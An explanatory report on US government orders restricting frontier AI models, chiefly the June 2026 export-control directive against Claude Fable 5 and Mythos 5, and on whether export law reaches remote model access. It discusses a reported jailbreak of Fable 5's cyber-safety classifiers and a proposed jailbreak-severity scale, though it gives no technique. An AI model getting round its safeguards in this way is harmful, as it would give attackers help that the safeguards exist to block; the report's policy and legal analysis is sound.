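# Government orders restricting frontier AI models, and how developers can prepare for them legally

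## What these orders are and what forms they take

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The leading American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind. No US federal statute requires them to hold a license before releasing a model, and until recently each developer decided for itself when to release and to whom. Governments have since begun to restrict particular models, both through directives, which are binding instructions about who may release, receive or use a model, and through informal requests, which have no legal force of their own.

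The best-known directive came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The order stood for 18 days.

### How a model reaches its users

Training a model produces a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Most users have only remote access, which means they send requests through an app or a programming interface and receive answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A developer can also give the weights to a chosen recipient, such as a cloud company with data centres abroad, or publish them for anyone to download, which is called an open release.

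Different laws apply to each route. Handing over weights most resembles what export law is meant to control. The main US statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which covers civilian goods and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules under it, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company can make an export under these rules without sending anything across a border. If it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, it has made a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected individual. In January 2025 BIS added an entry for model weights to its control list through the AI Diffusion Rule. It deleted the entry on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison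 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Export law is hard to apply to remote access because the weights don't move. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website when the June letter took the opposite position. Whether remote access counts as an export remains unsettled. But it is the easiest form of access to cut off, because the provider controls every session and can end them all at once. Remote access also exposes the provider to privacy law wherever its users live. Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to act against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

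Most of these restrictions are hard to apply to openly released models. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so an order to the developer comes too late, and the EAR generally don't cover published software and technology. Even the AI Diffusion Rule set up licensing for closed models and chips, according to Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*. A government that objects to an open model can still forbid its own agencies and contractors to use it.

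### What gives an instruction its force

A developer that receives a government instruction has to determine its legal basis. The strongest basis is a statute, a law passed by a legislature. Violating the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a US statute, exposes a company to civil and criminal penalties.

An agency writes a regulation under powers that a statute gives it. The regulation binds everyone it describes, and breaking it brings the statute's penalties. In many fields an agency must publish a draft and take comments before a rule binds anyone. Export control works faster. The November 2026 rule took effect on the day of publication, and BIS is taking comments for 60 days afterwards, as its own text, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), provides. (Anyone searching that text for "AI" should try "SI" as well: a recent executive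 order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".)

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot require anything of a private company unless a statute already allows it. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) argues that the Trump administration could not lawfully have imposed mandatory licensing by order alone, and that courts would have stopped an attempt. A developer that stays out of a voluntary program therefore breaks no law. The June 2026 order on advanced AI (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14409*, 2026) disclaims any mandatory license for new models, but a developer cannot rely on the order because a standard clause prevents anyone from enforcing any part of it against the government. Executive orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a broad order on AI on 30 October 2023, and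 President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

A letter to one company can be as binding as a regulation, because a regulation authorizes it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it now needs a license for specified exports, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter. A company that ignores the letter violates the regulations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his 12 June letter to Anthropic, according to Bloomberg News' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Such letters require little process before they are sent. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed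 to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Ignoring an informal request carries no penalty, but a developer may still feel pressure to comply because of what else the official could do. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, organisations that may use a model before the general public. OpenAI agreed. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to the practice as a long-term default but called compliance the strongest path to a wider release within weeks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, finds an implicit threat in the order that Anthropic had received two weeks earlier. These accounts are compatible, since a company can comply both because it wants an early release and because it has seen what happened to a competitor.

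The government sometimes announces a restriction before giving its legal basis. In a social media post on 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in another post that the company would be labelled a supply-chain risk. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* that neither man cited any legal authority. According to Anthropic's brief to a federal appeals court (Anthropic, 2026), the company received formal notice on 4 March. Until then, contractors wondering whether they could keep using Claude had only the posts to guide them.

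### The forms of intervention

A license requirement on one company has the same effect as a ban if it covers every foreign person in the world and the company has no license. It is milder only in that the company may go ahead once it has permission.

Exclusion from government purchasing works through contracts. In the United States, the main instrument is a supply-chain risk designation, a finding that bars a company's products from some or all federal purchasing. Private customers can keep using the products, at least in their private business. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), interpreted the March designation as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with that department, also called the Department of Defense.

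In pre-release review, the government gets access to a model before it goes on the market. Through Executive Order 14409, the government asks developers to give agencies up to 30 days of access to any "covered frontier model", meaning one that passes a classified threshold of cyber capability. Under the order, this period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, although press reports often describe it as 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does.

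When a regulator orders a named company to stop a service, it is enforcing a general law against that company within its own territory. The Italian order against DeepSeek, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), is based on the European Union's data protection regulation and covers only the data of people in Italy.

A general rule names no company. The two most relevant American ones are the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule that replaced most of it in November 2026. The replacement covers advanced chips and the data centres that hold them, and does not require licenses for models.

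The table gives an example of each form, plus the 2023 executive order and the GPT-5.6 request. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) is the source for the terms on which the June directive ended.

| Form and example | Issuer | Legal force | Notice given | Duration | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order: EO 14110, 30 October 2023 | President Biden | Binds agencies; companies only through powers in existing statutes | Public text; agencies had to act on it first | Until 20 January 2025 | Congressional Research Service |
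| General rule: AI Diffusion Rule, 15 January 2025 | BIS | Binding on paper; BIS never enforced it | Public text | BIS announced its end in May 2025 and removed most of it on 19 November 2026 | Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Regulator's order: DeepSeek in Italy, 30 January 2025 | Italian data protection authority | Binding; fines and a criminal penalty | Two days after a request for information | No end date | Garante Privacy |
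| Purchasing exclusion: Anthropic, 27 February 2026 | President Trump and the Department of Defense | Binding within federal contracting; Anthropic disputes it in court | None; formal notice came five days after the posts | No end date | Anthropic |
| Pre-release review: EO 14409, 2 June 2026 | President Trump | Voluntary for developers | Agencies had 60 days to design the process | No end date; up to 30 days of access per model | Federal Register |
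| License requirement: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department | Binding; civil and criminal penalties | None | 18 days | Fox Business |
| Informal request: GPT-5.6, made public 26 June 2026 | Trump administration | None | Some time before launch | 12 days, until clearance on 8 July | Center for American Progress |
| General rule: chips and remote computing, 19 November 2026 | BIS | Binding | Three days from public filing to effect | No end date | Morrison Foerster |

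### What recurs and what does not

The most consistent feature of these orders is short notice. Anthropic received the June letter at 5:21 p.m. and had to comply immediately, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The Italian authority issued a binding order two days after its first question. General rules take longer to write, but the people they bind may get little more warning, as the three days in November show.

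The binding measures against named companies also had no end date. The June letter applied "until further notice", and the Italian order imposed a "definitive" limit while the investigation was still open. Anyone planning around such an order has to assume it will last until someone lifts it.

These orders end in different ways. The two restrictions of June 2026 ended in talks. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos 5 for selected organisations on 26 June, in a letter that credited Anthropic with a commitment to work with the government on protocols and standards for releases. The purchasing exclusion led to two lawsuits under two statutes. DeepSeek could appeal to an ordinary Italian court, and had 60 days to do so because it was based abroad.

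The reasons for these orders also have little in common. Italy acted over privacy notices and data stored in China. The purchasing exclusion followed a dispute about the terms of a defence contract. Reuters (2026) reported that the June letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Anthropic understood the trigger to be a reported jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Preparing only for a finding about dangerous capabilities would therefore cover just one of these three cases.

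A measure's legal force has been a poor guide to its practical effect. The AI Diffusion Rule was a binding regulation with worldwide reach, but BIS never enforced it. The GPT-5.6 request was not legally binding, yet for 12 days it determined who could use the model. This pattern may not hold, because the sample is only eight measures and two of them applied to the same company during a political dispute. Developers still have reason to take an official's informal request as seriously as a published regulation.

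### Why governments act on one company at a time

The administration uses is-informed letters to restrict models mostly because it already has the power to send them and lacks the power to do anything broader. A licensing system for models would need an act of Congress. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported in June that Congress was stuck on AI with midterm elections approaching, and that the administration was filling the gap with export controls, voluntary testing and purchasing terms. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says Commerce had used the letters fairly regularly to stop particular sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often as a first step towards a public rule. Using one to restrict a commercial model used by the general public was new.

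A general rule is also harder to draft, because it has to describe the class of models it covers in terms a developer can check. In June 2026 the government had no such description. Executive Order 14409 had told agencies to develop the classified benchmark only ten days before Lutnick sent his letter. A letter avoids this problem because it only has to name the model. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest that BIS could publish a general control later, once it has determined which technical parameters are of concern.

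The less charitable explanation is that officials like the discretion. Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" places the executive order within a style of government that avoids rulemaking and, where it can, the courts. The essay adds that large developers may not mind, since a company with good access to the White House can do better by bargaining than under a published rule. The Center for American Progress concludes that the separate steps now amount to licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view on the day OpenAI announced its limited launch. However, nobody has publicly penalised a developer merely for skipping the review. Whether the steps amount to licensing is hard to test, because the administration finished the voluntary framework in August but has not published it. Conner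 (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking in October which models it covers. By late September the White House was also asking OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).

Regulators routinely enforce general laws against single companies, as the Italian authority did with DeepSeek, so an order isn't defective just because it targets one company. But DeepSeek could have read the data protection regulation before it offered its service to Italians, whereas Anthropic had no published standard for how well a model must resist attempts to bypass its safeguards. In its statement, Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments and asks for a statutory process for doing so.

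## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released both on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the general public with the strongest safeguards it had ever applied. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme whose members use the model to defend software against attack. Anthropic had already limited an earlier Mythos model to selected firms in April, because attackers could do great damage with a model that good at finding security flaws.

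The safeguards at issue in June were mainly classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop the main model from answering when a user appears to be asking for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Much of the later argument was about how far past them the reported bypass went.

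Anthropic says that it, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before the launch. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, though the company warned that somebody probably would eventually. Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the release. Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that, according to a person close to Anthropic, the company had received approval. A source told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), only that Anthropic had given notice several times and the government had not objected. The Axios account is easier to believe, because in early June the government had no formal procedure for approving a release.

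Anthropic also had some warning that export controls were possible. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House had threatened to use them a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign entity with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later noted that the entity was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider.

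### From Amazon's report to the letter

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon told the White House that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (Politico, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter himself. A person familiar with Amazon's side said the administration had asked for feedback. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

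On Friday morning the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others to decide what to do. That afternoon officials including Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. He did not agree to take the model down, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

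The two sides describe these conversations differently. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had begged the company for hours to cooperate and had used export controls as a last resort. A person close to Anthropic replied that officials had neither begged nor even asked, but had set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat. Axios' Anthropic source said the demand came at 1 p.m., in which case the deadline would have expired at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter arrived. Those hours were the company's last chance to offer something short of a shutdown, such as a pause for some users while it worked on a fix, but no published account mentions such an offer.

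The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Some later accounts confuse the call with the letter. For example, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, mistakenly says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter.

### What the letter required

Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license by letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence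 users in countries such as China and Russia. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the ECRA power before. Lawyers dispute whether either power applies to a model that stays on its developer's servers.

Lutnick named the military intelligence risk but gave no facts to support it. He did not describe the bypass, and Anthropic said on the evening of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. Without more detail, a company doesn't know what to fix to get the order lifted.

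Press descriptions of the letter are imprecise on two points that matter for complying with a similar one. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) refers to a license for "domestic transfer". The legal term is "in-country transfer", which under the EAR means a change of user or use within a single foreign country. Giving an American access inside the United States did not require a license. Many accounts, including Anthropic's, also refer to "foreign nationals", while Mayer Brown describes the letter as covering "foreign persons", an EAR term that excludes permanent residents. A company that can identify those users should check which term its own letter uses.

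### Why Americans lost access too

Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, and the order gave it no time to build a system that could. The order also covered foreign persons living in the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. An address or a payment card doesn't show citizenship. Anthropic could have applied for a license, but any use by a foreign person while it waited would have exposed the company to the penalties Lutnick had threatened. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running.

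Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that controls on foreign employees could also lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggested in passing that shutting everything down may also have served a political purpose. He gave no evidence for this, and the lack of a nationality check is enough to explain the shutdown. In an August letter to the administration, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) also treated the worldwide shutdown as something the directive had forced on the company.

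### How dangerous the bypass was

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case in a social media post on Saturday 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken through the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Rozenshtein quotes Sacks as describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof".

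Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global, he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that another part of the Commerce Department handled assessments and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. Neither Kessler nor Sacks offered a test result that outsiders could check.

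Anthropic said on 12 June that the technique was narrow and had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. In a 30 June post, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. By then Anthropic had tested other models on the same examples. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

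These retests are the best public evidence on either side, and they are strong evidence against the "cyber weapon" description. If a Chinese model can do everything in Amazon's report, keeping Fable 5 from Chinese military intelligence denied it none of the capabilities shown there. But a company ran these tests on its own product, and they cover only the examples Amazon happened to try. A weaker model may match Fable 5 on easy flaws and fall far behind on hard ones, so the tests don't show what Fable 5 could have done on a harder target with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos. According to Fortune (2026), administration officials maintained that it unlocked dangerous capabilities. Settling this would require the Amazon report and further testing on harder problems.

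Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the restrictions. Anthropic also shared the Amazon report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her view carries more weight than a signature on a letter, although Anthropic chose who saw the report.

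The bypass may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had already used Mythos. This would explain why Lutnick relied on a power about military intelligence users. It would also explain why the order covered Mythos 5, since a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict a model that mostly lacks them. An administration official gave Axios another reason, which no new safeguard from Anthropic would have addressed: the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

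### The partial relief of 26 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day from 12 June on, but neither side published a list of what the company had to do. On 18 June four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick to provide by 26 June the factual basis of the order, the criteria for lifting it and the name of whoever would decide. The senators were still asking for the criteria in August.

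On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. He wrote that Commerce had evaluated the "diversion risks" and that he had found appropriate safeguards in place for certain trusted partners. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 US institutions on the list, including major companies and government agencies. According to Axios, Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the scope of the license requirements if circumstances changed.

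The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. Under the wording that Axios and Semafor quote, Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 again but still needed a license for Fable 5, even though Fable 5 has the stronger safeguards. This order of release makes sense if Commerce cared mostly about who had access. It could approve a list of organisations by name for Mythos 5, but nobody could list Fable 5's users in advance because it was for the public. Restrictions may therefore be lifted sooner on a developer's most capable model than on a safer public one, if the more capable model goes only to identified customers.

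Mayer Brown's account puts one week between the two letters. The dates it gives are 12 and 26 June, which makes it two.

### The withdrawal of 30 June and its terms

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether. He wrote on X that BIS had evaluated the diversion risks that the two models "now presented", and that a license was no longer needed for either, including for foreign persons in the United States. Fox Business reported that he said in another post that Commerce had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is notable because the executive order he was working under says it creates no requirement for government permission.

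Anthropic's main technical concession was a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but this is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would resist new techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8.

Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a government body's view. If it is accurate, CAISI's work gives the government little support for claiming that the old safeguards were too weak to leave in place. Kessler's testimony and CAISI's finding could still both be right. CAISI may have formed its view only after 12 June, and safeguards that are strong overall can have one serious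 flaw.

In the withdrawal letter, Lutnick recorded three commitments by Anthropic. The company would look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's own post was more specific. The company promised:

- early access for designated government partners to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and staff to work beside government evaluators;
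- quick notice to the government of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, access to new safeguards for independent testing, and threat intelligence reports before publication;
- dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research on AI security;
- work with the government and competitors towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the whole industry.

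It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it went further beyond existing tools, worked for more kinds of attack, took less effort to use or was easier to find. Such a scale would have been useful on 12 June, when the two sides had no shared way to rate the bypass.

Commerce reserved the right to reconsider the withdrawal and reimpose a license requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments", according to a Reuters report that quotes the letter (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and the passage it quotes supports this reading. It is also unclear whether "commitments"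 means only the three in the letter or extends to the longer list in Anthropic's post. A developer negotiating similar terms should try to have its commitments written out in one document that defines a breach.

Accounts differ on how the episode ended. S&P Global wrote in mid-July that Commerce had "partially reversed" the restriction, which fits the letter of 26 June but does not account for the one of 30 June. Lutnick's post, Anthropic's announcement and the senators' letter all describe a full withdrawal. Access returned gradually after the license requirement ended. Fable 5 returned on Anthropic's own services on 1 July, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow as quickly as possible. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over wider access to Mythos 5 for domestic and foreign Glasswing partners.

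### How Commerce issued the letter

In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his prepared statement for the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July, Kessler (2026) asked for more enforcement staff and did not mention Anthropic. When committee members asked about the June letter, he explained that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process for licenses and don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. An application from Anthropic to keep serving foreign customers would therefore have gone through more formal review than the order that required it.

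Officials outside Commerce were also involved, however. The Treasury Secretary and senior White House staff had been on the calls with Amodei, and the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings. But the process did not require another department to examine the evidence and record its agreement. Persuading the State or Defense Department therefore gives a developer no formal way to stop a letter, though it may still help informally.

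Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary framework. According to S&P Global, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS could restrict the spread of a model if its developer ignored the process set out in the June executive order.

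## Whether US export controls reach an AI model

Export control law grew up around things that move, such as machine tools, blueprints and software on a disk. An is-informed letter adds a license requirement to an export, so there has to be an export in the first place. A lawyer assessing an order like the one of 12 June therefore has five questions to answer, in this order:

1. Is the model an item subject to the EAR?
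2. Has the developer exported or released it?
3. Does the power that Commerce cites fit the end use, the country and the recipient?
4. Did Commerce follow the process that the statute requires?
5. Does an exclusion apply, such as the one for published software?

The government has good answers to the first two questions for model weights, but much weaker ones for a customer who only types prompts. The June letter covered both weights and prompting. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as stretching laws about technology transfers to cover "the mere usage" of a model.

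### Is the model an item subject to the EAR?

Under BIS's *Part 734*, every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere in the world is subject to the EAR, unless an exclusion applies. This includes items that are not on the Commerce Control List, BIS's list of goods, software and technology that need a license for some destinations. Unlisted items, known as EAR99, can usually be exported without a license, but BIS can still require one by letter, so a developer gains little protection from its model being unlisted.

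A model may not, however, meet ECRA's definition of "technology", which is information necessary for the development, production or use of a commodity, software or other technology. (Mayer Brown says the EAR use "required" instead of "necessary", but Rozenshtein quotes them as using "necessary" too.) Model weights fit the definition reasonably well because nobody can run the model without them, and Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control.

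The term "model" is vaguer than "weights" or "source code". Lutnick's letter named two models, and Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. The EAR definition of "technology" does include the word "models", but it has since at least 1996, when the word can't have referred to AI models like these.

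It also matters whether weights are technology or software, because the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. BIS chose technology in January 2025, when it listed weights under the number 4E091 (E marks technology, and D marks software). A developer could argue that weights are closer to object code, so giving them to a foreign colleague in the United States would not be a deemed export. That argument would be hard to win. Even Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay critical of the June letter, accepts that access to weights is probably a release of technology.

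### The status of the AI Diffusion Rule

The 4E091 entry was still formally in force in June 2026, though sources disagree about this. Rozenshtein writes that President Trump rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule immediately on retaking office, and Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. But in May 2025 Commerce only issued a press release saying it would not enforce the rule. Commerce "announced" a rescission in one version of the release and "initiated" one in the other, which may explain some of the confusion.

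The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found on 12 May 2026 that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule, which therefore remained legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). Commerce told the auditors that the rule would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until the department finished a new rulemaking. BIS had sent the White House a final rule in February 2026 to rescind parts of the old one, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The entry for weights therefore remained in effect until the November rule.

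Commerce therefore had a control on weights available when it wrote to Anthropic, but did not cite it. Commerce had told the industry that it would not enforce the rule. The entry also covered only certain closed-source weights (Kirkland & Ellis, 2025), and Fable 5's customers never received any weights. These are better reasons to avoid the control than the one Harvard Law Review gives, which is that the rule was gone.

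The rule still matters for transfers that developers made while it was in the regulations. The law firm Pillsbury notes that ECRA has a five-year limitation period, and that complications could arise under General Prohibition 10, which restricts dealing in items after a known violation. A later administration could in theory bring a claim against a developer that sent covered weights abroad without a license between the compliance date of 15 May 2025 and the rule's deletion. The developer could answer that it relied on Commerce's announcement, and should keep a record showing this.

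### Has anything been exported or released?

Part 734 defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. A deemed export counts as an export to the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A "release" happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges either with a foreign person in speech or writing.

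A person abroad who sends prompts to Fable 5 receives only its answers and sees none of its weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review adds that when BIS revised these definitions in 2016, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

The essay also compares a model's answers to object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source code, slowly and imperfectly, yet BIS does not treat giving someone object code inside the United States as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat answers more strictly when they reveal far less about the underlying system. The analogy is limited, because the object-code exclusion applies only to deemed exports, and sending object code abroad is an ordinary export.

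#### The three advisory opinions

Cloud companies have relied on three BIS advisory opinions for more than a decade. BIS (2009) told a company that providing computing capacity over the internet is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The provider therefore didn't have to ask about users' nationality. "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports" (2011, listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions*) concerned foreign IT administrators. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to customers abroad who used finished applications on an American server without downloading them.

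The 2014 opinion is the closest analogy to using an AI model, because the customer used someone else's software and not just their computers. Its weakness for developers is that BIS wrote that there was no export of software, "although there may be export of technology in this context". If a model is technology, as BIS's 2025 classification of weights suggests, Commerce can argue that the opinion gave no assurance about models. Developers can reply that technology, too, is exported only if it moves or is revealed.

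The earlier opinions help less than their reputation suggests. In 2009 the customers ran their own programs on their own data, and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas an AI developer supplies the model itself. Nixon Peabody (2011) warned that the opinions covered a limited range of scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the user. BIS also wrote in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The opinions are good evidence of how BIS read the law, but they would not stop it from taking a new view of a new technology.

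#### The Remote Access Security Act

Members of Congress have been trying to give BIS the power it claimed in June. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act (Baker McKenzie, *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The bill would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Its sponsor, Mike Lawler, said in the debate that existing controls do not apply to remote access (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Four senators had introduced a companion bill in December, and the Office of Sen. McCormick (2025) said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign developers train models on American chips in the cloud.

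These statements weaken Commerce's position, although courts tend to give little weight to what later legislators say about an older statute. Another supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that the law does not "explicitly" cover remote access, so Commerce could argue that the bill would clarify a power it already has. The advocacy group FDD Action was still campaigning for the bill on 25 June, nearly two weeks after Lutnick's letter (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

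According to the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, BIS acknowledged in 2023 that its chip rules did not cover renting computing power from the cloud. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS addressed this indirectly by presuming that some cloud services sold for training models would end in an unlicensed export of the finished weights. BIS would not have needed that presumption if it had believed that cloud access was itself an export.

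Under the bill's definition, developers would lose most of the argument. The definition covers access by any foreign person over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It isn't limited to people from particular countries, although one supporter told the House that it concerned people from countries such as China and Russia. It would seem to cover a French student in Boston using a model on a server in Virginia. It also includes access on a "negligent" basis, so a provider that made no effort to check who its users were could face civil penalties.

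### The arguments that access is an export

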